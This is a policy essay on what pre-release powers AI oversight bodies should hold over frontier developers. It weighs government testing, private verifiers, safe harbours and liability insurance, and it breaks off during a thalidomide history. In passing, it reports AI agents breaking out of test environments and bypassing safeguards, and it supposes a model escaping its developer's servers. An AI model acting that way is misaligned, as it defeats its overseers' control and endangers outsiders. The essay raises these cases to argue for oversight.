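# What powers AI oversight agencies should have over developers before a model is released

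## The powers in question and the bodies that might hold them

Pre-deployment powers are legal powers that a public body can use over an AI developer before it releases a model. An agency with these powers might demand documents, examine the model, test it, and delay or forbid its release, whether or not the company agrees. The debate mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten. The American and British governments already test some of these companies' models before release, but only with the companies' consent. Whether voluntary testing is enough depends on which powers an agency needs and who should hold them.

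### From training to release

A developer makes a model in two stages. During pretraining, it feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, until the model predicts the next word or word-piece well. During post-training, it trains the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Post-training once took about 1% of the computing power, but by July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put its share at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. This complicates regulation because a law that applies only above some amount of training compute can miss a small model with strong abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024 beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that never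 became law.

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may let the system read its private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Outsiders see none of this, so regulators can't learn about it from the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public chatbot generates.

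A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights and sell access through a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), which lets it watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights, after which anybody can copy them and the company can't recall them. Even a restricted release can become public. Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

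An outside body could check a developer's security and risk assessment before a large training run begins, test unfinished versions during training, review the model when internal use starts, or examine the finished model before release. After release, it could still order changes or a withdrawal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the constitutional limits on model licensing in the United States, considers separate gates for training, publishing the weights and API access. A check at release comes too late if the model has already been stolen, a risk Anderljung and colleagues stress, or has already spent months writing its developer's code. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product regulation, where obligations begin when a product reaches the market.

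### Four groups of powers

The powers fall into four groups: information, access, testing and decision.

An information right lets an agency require notices, documents, test results or answers from staff. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will require large developers to register and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration matters because officials need to know which company to ask for information. Kwon and Casper describe a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could request a developer's code, data and weights. If a developer used a model only internally, however, officials would have no reason to make a request. New York's register won't fix this, because it will list companies but not the systems they run internally. Staff interviews can reveal what a developer leaves out of its documents,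 since an engineer under questioning may have to discuss a test that went badly.

An agency could have different levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets a tester only send the model inputs and read its outputs, which is roughly what a paying customer can do. White-box access lets a tester examine or modify the model's weights and internal workings, for example to trace the computation behind an answer, or to retrain the model to stop refusing and see what it can then do. An agency might also want to enter premises or read logs, the records of what a model did and who used it. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper point out.

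AI testers now often get more access than a customer has, but less than full white-box access. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can then find out whether a model can help with a weapon, where an ordinary user would only get a refusal. But the developer prepares the version they test, and testers without further access have to trust that it matches the one the developer will release.

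Testing means running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An agency can run them itself or order the developer or a third party to run them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some on models that had not yet been released. An agency that runs its own tests needs staff and money. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Ordering a developer to test costs the state much less, but it lets the developer, which wants to pass, decide how the tests are set up. A right to test is of little use without a right of access, because the agency could then test only what customers can already buy.

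Powers of decision, or stop powers, let an agency delay, restrict or forbid the release or use of a model. They can also be used to allow an activity under conditions. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly and is subject to special restrictions when it does. Anderljung and colleagues cite this as a precedent because research flights, like research models, can endanger people. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "release gate" at which an unpersuaded regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training. Officials may be unwilling to use a stop power they hold on paper. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governance capacity in tiers, and one of its criteria is whether an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024.

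These powers need penalties behind them, since a company could otherwise ignore an agency's demands without consequence. Anderljung and colleagues list public naming of violators, fines, loss of a licence and exclusion from the market. They also note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors of listed companies. If launching a month early earns more than the fine costs, a company may treat the fine as a business expense. A threat to its right to operate, or to an executive's career, is harder to treat that way.

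### Consent, defaults and timing

An agency can run the same test under a voluntary agreement or a statutory power, and the two may look alike from day to day. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for evaluation before release and support testing in classified environments. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary. Unlike these agreements, a statutory duty lasts until the legislature changes it, and a company cannot decline to take part.

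The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies which cooperate by choice can still keep a new model from testers until its launch or stay silent about an incident, and that nothing ensures "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The power to stop a release exists for such disagreements between agency and developer. But a statute is not automatically stronger than voluntary cooperation. A law that entitled an agency only to written summaries would give it less access than it has now, when companies voluntarily lend it models without safeguards.

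Statutory schemes also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a notification regime, the developer must tell the regulator and perhaps wait, but may proceed unless the regulator acts. Under an approval regime, also called licensing, the developer may not release the product until the regulator approves it. Suppose a company files its test results while the agency's few specialists are busy with another model. Under notification with a 30-day wait, the company can release the model on day 31. Under approval, it must wait until the agency has reviewed the file. A slow or underfunded agency therefore exposes the public to unreviewed models under notification, but delays the developer and its would-be customers under approval.

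Approval and notification also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under approval, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the company must demonstrate safety through testing, threat modelling and analysis. The agency has to find a reason to object if the company only needs to notify it. The categories can blur in practice. For example, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, applies the word "licensing" to a federal framework whose text the administration had not published.

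Authorities can act before or after a model causes harm. Courts and regulators that act afterwards have better evidence, because the harm has already happened. This works tolerably well when harms are small, visible and repairable. Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models may not fit that description, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and copies spread fast. An agency that acts earlier has to rely on a prediction, and if the prediction is wrong, it holds back a useful product whose benefits never become visible. A middle option is to fine a company for skipping a required test, even if nobody got hurt.

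Adversarial engagement is oversight that does not depend on the developer's consent and assumes that the developer's interests may differ from the public's. It need not be hostile. A tax inspector may get on well with a company's accountant for years, but can still examine the books without the company's permission. Interests can differ even when everyone acts in good faith, because a developer collects the revenue from an early launch but shares the risk with everyone else. Most companies would probably cooperate most of the time, but the power is needed because nobody can predict which release a company would refuse to cooperate on.

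### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) set out an early version of many of these ideas. It proposed three building blocks: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to make developers comply. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some were discussing powers over their own employers. The paper states that not every author endorsed every claim.

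*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* describes increasingly strict options for securing compliance. The least strict are self-regulation and voluntary certification, which the paper considers likely to be insufficient alone. A supervisory authority could request information, investigate sites, require audits and impose fines. The strictest option is to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The paper compares the deployment licence to drug approval and the development licence to the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess security risks and submit to inspections.

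"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It says licensing might be excessive for models of that time. It also warns that early rules could become outdated and hard to change, burden small entrants and strengthen incumbents, and that the industry could capture an agency with less expertise than its own.

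Some of the evidence they lacked is now available. The Commons committee reported in November 2026 that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, which makes the dangers harder to dismiss as speculative. These findings do not address the worry about regulatory capture, which bears directly on who should hold the powers. The 2023 paper took no position on that question.

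### Candidates for the job

CAISI, a small unit of the US Commerce Department housed within NIST, was renamed CAISSI in 2026. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an awkward brief for a body that might one day have to stop an American company's release. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, the unit receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader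 in November, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It has the staff that CAISI lacks, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office has statutory powers over developers. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

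A government could give legal powers to an institute that already tests models, or create a separate regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, prefers a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Separation might preserve the testers' good relations with companies, but it would require a reliable way to get from worrying test results to decisions, which the Ada Lovelace Institute says Britain now lacks.

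The British government is unconvinced that it should legislate. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. He has a point about leverage, since the Commons committee observes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. But his argument concerns which governments can use such powers effectively, and it has much less force in the United States, where many of those developers are based.

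The remaining candidates are private bodies. Under private governance, the state licenses them to set standards for developers and check compliance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a family of proposals in which these independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to certify developers against safety outcomes chosen by the state. Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, proposes a version called "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account.

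## The case for private oversight bodies and the case that they are too weak before release

Hadfield developed the idea of regulatory markets with Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when they first published it and later co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a market in which governments decide what outcomes regulation has to achieve, private regulators (companies or non-profits) compete to achieve them, and regulated companies choose which regulator to buy from.

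The government audits the private regulators' results but leaves the methods to them. For example, it might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks. Hadfield and Clark suggest in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that a private regulator could then build its own machine-learning tools and require its client banks to allow automatic sampling of their transactions. This differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what counts as success.

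Hadfield and Clark think that existing approaches have one of two deficits. Legislatures and agencies have a technical deficit: they struggle to turn a broad demand, such as "make AI safe", into technical requirements before the technology changes. Most governments have therefore turned to outside standards bodies, which produces a democratic deficit because private companies end up deciding for everybody else how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation, which is a question about values. In a regulatory market, elected governments would answer the questions about values, and private specialists would work out how to test for the results.

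Clark and Hadfield also want to draw private investment into the science of regulation because, they argue, governments can't match what technology companies spend on research. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Hadfield made the same case for AI testing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She writes that funding CAISI to run the tests isn't enough, because adequate tests don't exist yet and the small organizations that do the best independent work depend on whatever access they can negotiate. This is a good argument for spending more on the science of testing but a weaker one for private testers in particular, since a government could also pay for that research with grants or a levy on developers.

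### Ball's opt-in version

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, turned the idea into a voluntary scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission, whose members might include the director of NIST and congressional and presidential appointees. The commission would license private bodies that can show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards. A developer that wants a certificate would choose a body, meet its standards and submit to an annual audit.

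In return, the developer gets a safe harbour, which is protection from some legal liability for those who meet a standard. Here it protects against tort claims, in which people sue whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. If a customer used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. Ball compares this to phone scams, whose victims can't sue the phone company.

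The private body can revoke the certificate of a developer that breaks its standards, which ends the safe harbour. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent loses the protection even if it is still certified. The commission periodically audits the private bodies, decides whether to renew their licences, and can revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from its developer's own servers during internal deployment and harmed outsiders, they could still sue the developer. Ball also offers weaker versions. In one, the full protection might apply only to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

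Ball expects developers to join because the alternative is unattractive. Without a statute, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards case by case, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. One bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

He argues that a central regulator would be vulnerable to pressure from other professions and industries, as well as to capture by the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reasons to slow AI down, and a single agency with power over every frontier model would give them one place to lobby. He also doubts that Congress would fund it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has bipartisan support for that job but still has old computer systems and too little money. Developers might also share sensitive safety information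 more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

Competition matters to Ball for a similar reason. Nobody yet knows how to govern AI well, so he wants several bodies to try different methods, including audits by AI agents, and he wants developers to be able to leave a body whose rules have become pointlessly expensive. He relies on collective punishment to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. If companies A and B both choose a lax body and a model from company B causes a major harm, the commission can revoke that body's licence, and company A then loses its safe harbour too. Company A therefore has a reason to avoid lax bodies.

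In *On Private Governance*, an earlier essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explains why private bodies can move faster than governments. A government can imprison people and seize their property, so citizens rightly want it to change its rules slowly and predictably. Private bodies have no such powers, so they can experiment. That is a fair point about flexibility, but without those powers a private body also has no way to compel a developer that refuses to listen.

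### Leicht's reply

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, likes Ball's general approach and wants markets to lead AI development, but he doubts the approach would work for the rare release where the stakes are highest. The safe harbour attracts developers only if they fear lawsuits. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht argues that a company may not fear them if it believes it is about to release something that will change the world. It would expect a transformed society, rather than a court applying today's tort law, to judge its actions, so it might skip certification. Leicht grants that these are edge cases, but he thinks many of the plausible ways for AI to go badly wrong are concentrated in them.

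Leicht argues that if the company does opt out, the private bodies have "little grounds to adversarially interact" with it before release. The details of Ball's scheme support Leicht's argument. The commission can investigate private bodies and the developers they certify, but Ball explicitly denies it broad power to make rules. Audits happen once a year, and no step in the scheme depends on a release. The heaviest penalty for a developer is losing its safe harbour, which a developer that never joined does not have. A private body could write a standard that required tests before each release, and a developer that valued its certificate would probably comply, but nobody in the scheme could make a developer delay a release if it no longer valued the certificate.

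Leicht concludes that the government would need its own broad capacity to step in, because no clear line separates the models that need prior review from ordinary commercial ones. To find the dangerous models, officials would have to examine the ordinary ones too, which the private bodies would already be doing. Leicht could accept the inefficiency of paying for two sets of experts, but he doubts that governments would keep funding theirs. If private bodies handled the AI problems that voters notice, politicians would have less reason to fund public experts for a danger that might be years away, and the public capacity could shrink. A single public agency would avoid this, because its spending on current problems would also train the people needed for later ones.

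Leicht predicts this withering but offers no case where it happened. The prediction is plausible, though, and supporters of private oversight describe something similar. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, and he and Hadfield warn in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules because it looks like accountability. They mean industry policing itself, and they would say that licensed verifiers are different. But in either case, a legislator who can point to a certificate has less reason to vote for an agency's budget.

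Leicht also worries about secrecy. Governments increasingly treat advanced models as strategic assets, and a developer could argue that its most sensitive information isn't safe with a private organisation, an argument that is much harder to make against a government inspector. Some developers might then win exemptions while their competitors remained under private oversight, or most of the important work might move under direct government supervision, leaving the private bodies with little to do. The government could instead require private bodies to meet strict security standards. Leicht prefers this, but it would make entering the market expensive and let officials decide, in effect, which private bodies could exist, weakening the competition among many overseers that Ball proposes.

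Good auditing makes this problem worse, because an auditor who needs to see more gives the developer a stronger security excuse to refuse access. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the auditing organisation AVERI. Its founding framework, Brundage (2026), has 47 co-authors. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

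Leicht also thinks that Ball's incentive would discourage tort reform. The incentive works only while developers fear tort liability, so lawmakers who wanted developers to opt in would have to keep a liability system that Ball himself considers arbitrary. Companies in other new industries would still face that system, with no private scheme to protect them.

### An example with numbers

A company could opt out for purely financial reasons, even if it expected the courts to work as usual. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. But the developer is worth only $200 billion, and a court can't take more than that, so its expected liability is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion.

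Now suppose that certification would delay the release and cost the company $3 billion in lost revenue. Even if the safe harbour removed the entire liability, the company would save only $2 billion, so it would opt out. The delay would still be worth it for society if the review reduced the risk by more than 30%, since that would avert over $3 billion in expected harm (leaving aside what customers lose by waiting).

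In general, if *p* is the probability of the disaster, *H* the harm, *W* the company's worth and *C* the cost of delay, the safe harbour is worth at most *p* × min(*H*, *W*) to the company as protection against the disaster. The company will opt in for that reason only if this amount exceeds *C*. What matters to society is the full expected harm, *p* × *H*, which is the larger amount whenever the harm would exceed the company's worth.

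The result depends on the numbers. A company worth more than $300 billion would opt in, and so would the original company if the chance of disaster were above 1.5%. The safe harbour also protects against smaller, likelier claims, and if that protection were worth another $1 billion or more, the original company would opt in. So many developers might join. But Leicht's reason for opting out weakens the incentive. If the company thought there was only an even chance that courts would still matter after its release, its expected liability would fall to $1 billion. A company that expects to transform the economy will also see a few months' delay as very expensive.

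Ball's limits on the safe harbour weaken the incentive further. If the trillion-dollar harm came from a model that escaped during internal deployment, the safe harbour wouldn't apply, and a certificate would save the company nothing on that risk. A certificate would also save it nothing under the version with a $500 million ceiling, though the company would gain a presumption in its favour at trial. The softer versions address the complaint that Ball's scheme is too lenient on developers, but they also give developers less reason to join.

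Ball's own view of liability makes this problem worse for him. Replying to readers on Hyperdimensional, he argued that companies tend to ignore liabilities large enough to ruin them, much as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC doesn't plan in much detail for an invasion of Taiwan. He meant this as a reason not to rely on tort law to prevent catastrophes, and it's a good one. But his scheme offers companies protection from liability, and a company that ignores ruinous liability won't give up much for that protection.

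### Does the objection reach compulsory schemes?

Hadfield and Clark's version avoids the opt-out problem because developers can't opt out. Hadfield has since written that "catastrophic risks are too consequential to leave optional", though she accepts voluntary verification for everyday risks, such as a chatbot that might steer a teenager towards self-harm. Fathom still describes a voluntary model on its website, in which companies that pass earn a "gold standard" seal and states can add legal benefits. On whether developers may refuse oversight before a dangerous release, Hadfield is closer to Leicht than to Ball's 2025 paper.

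Ball has moved as well. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published in 2026, he writes that a government could require the largest developers to hold certificates, or could reward them with a safe harbour or government contracts. He wants the auditors to look at the whole company, including its internal use of AI to build better AI. Even a voluntary certificate would be costly to lose, he argues, because few large corporations would buy from an uncertified developer and insurers would be reluctant to cover it. (He discloses in the same essay that he is affiliated with Fathom and about to join OpenAI.)

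These market pressures would probably influence a company that needs customers. They would have much less effect on one that planned to use its best model only for its own research, because it would have no buyers to reassure.

Ball's newer essay is also relevant to the worry about duplicate capacity. He would leave testing for national security threats to the government, which already has much of the relevant knowledge, and he says private auditors would free scarce officials for work that only they can do. If that happened, the government would keep many of the experts Leicht wants it to have. But Ball describes their work with developers as collaboration. If experts can test a model only when its developer agrees, the developer could still release it after they warned that it was dangerous.

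In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, a lawyer who studied AI governance at Harvard, proposes filling that gap with a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if a company used them only internally. A developer that disagreed with a finding could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The agency could also enforce the rules directly, and could write a rule itself if the organisation failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

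Thomas's proposal needs the public agency for legal as well as practical reasons. In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine prevents a private body's rules from binding anyone until the government approves them. So a private body there would need a public supervisor to have real power over unwilling developers.

Thomas argues for a private body because he doesn't expect Congress to give an ordinary agency the same money, speed and freedom to hire, though he admits that it could in theory. He estimates that a very good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't pass laws that let civil servants earn that much. Ball is less pessimistic in his 2025 paper, where he concedes that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable experts despite government pay. Judging by the British institute's technical staff, a government can hire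 such people when it tries, though perhaps not as many as the companies can.

Thomas's design doesn't avoid the cost of duplication, because he would build the supervising agency around CAISI's evaluators, and these public experts would still be checking the work of private ones. But it does provide a reason to keep the public experts, since the agency would have legal duties it couldn't perform without staff. Congress might still not fund those duties properly.

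Leicht's argument shows that opt-in schemes can't adequately protect against the most dangerous releases without a public agency able to step in, but it doesn't rule out private bodies in general. If membership is compulsory and an agency can intervene directly, his remaining objections are about cost and who should do which tests.

Stein (2024), a study of auditing in nine other regimes, finds that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the kind of audit. For advanced AI, the study favours public involvement in the deepest tests of the models themselves. This would help with the problem of secrecy, because a developer would find it harder to refuse deep access to a government tester. Private auditors could still do the more routine checking.

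The small number of developers also weakens the case for an elaborate private market in oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private sector of assessors from scratch. Competition among overseers makes most sense when there are many clients. With only five, an overseer that loses one might lose a fifth of the market, or all of its own income.

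Critics who want less regulation have also noticed that private oversight depends on the state. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, observes that verifiers need licences, access to private systems and the authority to compel disclosure, so a supposedly market-based scheme depends on fairly strong enforcement. He would rather control access to particular dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on their customers. That could reduce misuse of a model on sale, but it wouldn't help if the danger came from the developer's own use of the model, where there is no outside customer to check.

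### Who chooses and pays the checker

Weil's main criticism is that developers usually pick and pay the body that certifies them, a weakness that compulsion doesn't fix. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. Competition, which supporters expect to improve the verifiers, would then make them more lenient. Weil and Stout both see a parallel with the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil thinks a safe harbour makes the problem worse, because a developer then does only what earns the certificate instead of looking for every sensible way to reduce risk.

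The usual answer to concerns about a lax verifier is that the government can revoke its licence. Ball gave this answer when a reader asked what would stop a "very cavalier private regulator". But he added that revocation would be very hard for a state to do, since every client would lose its protection at once, so the harm would have to be quite bad to justify it. This seriously limits oversight before release, because the threat may make verifiers more careful but the state would carry it out only after a disaster. The threat also becomes less credible as more companies join the same verifier. If three of the five largest developers used one lax body, a commission would hesitate to strip all three of protection because of one developer's conduct.

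Weil sees a deeper problem with licensing. To keep verifiers honest, the government needs experts who can question their technical judgements and stand up to powerful companies. If it had such experts, it would have much less reason to outsource the checking. Supporters can reply that supervising a few verifiers takes fewer people than testing every model. That is probably true, but the supervisors would still have to understand the tests well enough to recognise a bad one.

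Weil, a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which republished his essay, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The government would set a minimum amount of cover for each developer and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer would do the verifier's job, and would lose its own money if it was too lenient. It would assess the developer, set a premium, monitor the company during the policy and demand fixes as a condition of cover. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

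Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety certifier. Supporters of IVOs cite it because manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. He argues that having manufacturers pay works now because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it could hurt, and so demands a safe one. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

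However, insurance has trouble at the same point as the safe harbour. If the company in the example had to buy $50 billion of cover, $250 billion would be available to pay for the trillion-dollar disaster. The expected bill for the company and its insurer together would rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still less than the $3 billion cost of delay. The insurer's own expected loss would be only $500 million, so it might simply charge a somewhat larger premium and let the release go ahead. Weil accepts this. He calls insurers the right verifiers for the "insurable layer" of harms and wants "targeted public oversight" of risks too large for any premium to reflect.

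He has other ideas for those larger risks. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages if any one of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do for reactor accidents. Each company would then have a reason to watch its competitors. Courts could also impose heavy damages after a near miss. These measures would raise the expected cost of carelessness, but they wouldn't let anyone examine or delay a particular model.

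Insurers may not want the job. Ball wrote that no insurer really wants to cover AI because nobody can model the risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the problem to a lack of information, since insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their clients' security. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. He says they can charge more when they're unsure, which would reward developers for being open. This seems right for moderate harms, but if a model might be dangerous in a way nobody has seen before, an insurer would have to guess, and a high premium might reflect the insurer's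 ignorance more than the danger.

### What legislatures did with the idea

Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, and Californian lawmakers considered a version of it in SB 813. Under the bill, the state attorney general would have accredited private organisations, and developers that met those organisations' standards would have been protected from tort liability. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

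Connecticut enacted a more cautious version in an AI law that spring. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a multi-year pilot. A certificate will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully shield it from liability, so people who are harmed can still win. This partly answers Weil's complaint about safe harbours, but it gives developers less reason to take part. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the approach. Hadfield and Freedman report that an Ohio bill would require courts to presume a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to verification by a licensed IVO.

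None of these schemes would let an IVO hold back a release by a developer that hadn't signed up. A survey of American state laws and the EU's AI Act, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026), found that most laws that give outside checkers a role make their use optional, and that compulsory audits are rare. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make licensed IVOs compulsory for the largest developers.

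Illinois has already made outside audits compulsory without a licensing scheme or a safe harbour. MINT Research reports that from January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Each developer will still hire its own auditor.

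## What other safety regulators can do before a product is used

Leicht objected that under private oversight, nobody could make an unwilling developer wait. Several American regulators have this power over companies, and some have used it for decades. Their history shows how the powers to question, inspect, test and stop a company depend on one another, and the harm that delay can cause.

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 covers drugs, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear plants. Title 12 of the U.S. Code governs bank examinations, and Title 49 governs road vehicle safety. Driverless cars in California also need permits under section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which covers mergers, protects competition rather than safety, but it has an unusually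 neat way of dealing with delay.

| Field | Information | Access | Testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Application with trial results | Factories and trial records | Company runs trials to a legal standard | No sale without approval; 30-day wait before human trials |
| New chemicals | Notice 90 days before manufacture | Premises and records | Regulator can order the company to test | No manufacture until the regulator makes a finding |
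| Large mergers | Notice, then a possible second request | Documents and sworn testimony | Agency analyses company data | Waiting period; only a court can block the deal |
| Nuclear plants | Safety analysis and event reports | Resident inspectors | Operator tests while inspectors watch | Licence to build and to operate |
| Banks | Regular reports and answers to examiners | Books, premises and staff | Supervisors run stress tests on large banks | Charter to open; orders to stop unsafe practices |
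| Road vehicles (federal) | Defect and crash reports | Factories and records | Company tests first; regulator tests some cars after sale | Company certifies itself; regulator can order a recall |
| Driverless cars (California) | Safety case, test mileage and crash reports | Crash footage on request | Company completes required test miles | Permit for each stage; suspension or restrictions |

In most of these fields, the company runs and pays for the tests before release, and the regulator decides whether the results are good enough. The same is broadly true of aircraft certification and European car approval, where much of the checking is also delegated. So an AI agency wouldn't necessarily need to run every evaluation itself, but it would need enough expertise to reject a bad one and enough legal power to enforce its decision.

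### Thalidomide and the drug laws

Congress passed the 1938 drug law after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The law set up a notification regime, in which a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. In an oral history recorded by the FDA, she recalled that a drug could go on sale because the staff forgot the deadline, and she understood that this had happened once. The agency had only about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, and several worked half-time.

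In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey's supervisors at the Food and Drug Administration gave her the file because she was new and they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. As Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes, she had no evidence that the drug was dangerous, but the law let her declare an application incomplete if she explained what was missing. When the company sent more material, a new 60-day review period began.

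Kelsey and two other reviewers found gaps in the application. Lee Geismar, a chemist who could read German, noticed mistakes in the company's translations. A pharmacologist pointed out that the drug might look safe in animals because their bodies absorbed so little of it. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies. In November she told Merrell that the application was incomplete.

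Early in 1961 Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer assessing thalidomide, read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after months on the drug. Joseph Murray, who represented Merrell, the company applying to sell it in the United States, had also seen the letter but didn't mention it in several phone calls until she asked. She then requested more evidence about nerve damage, and the company found several American cases.

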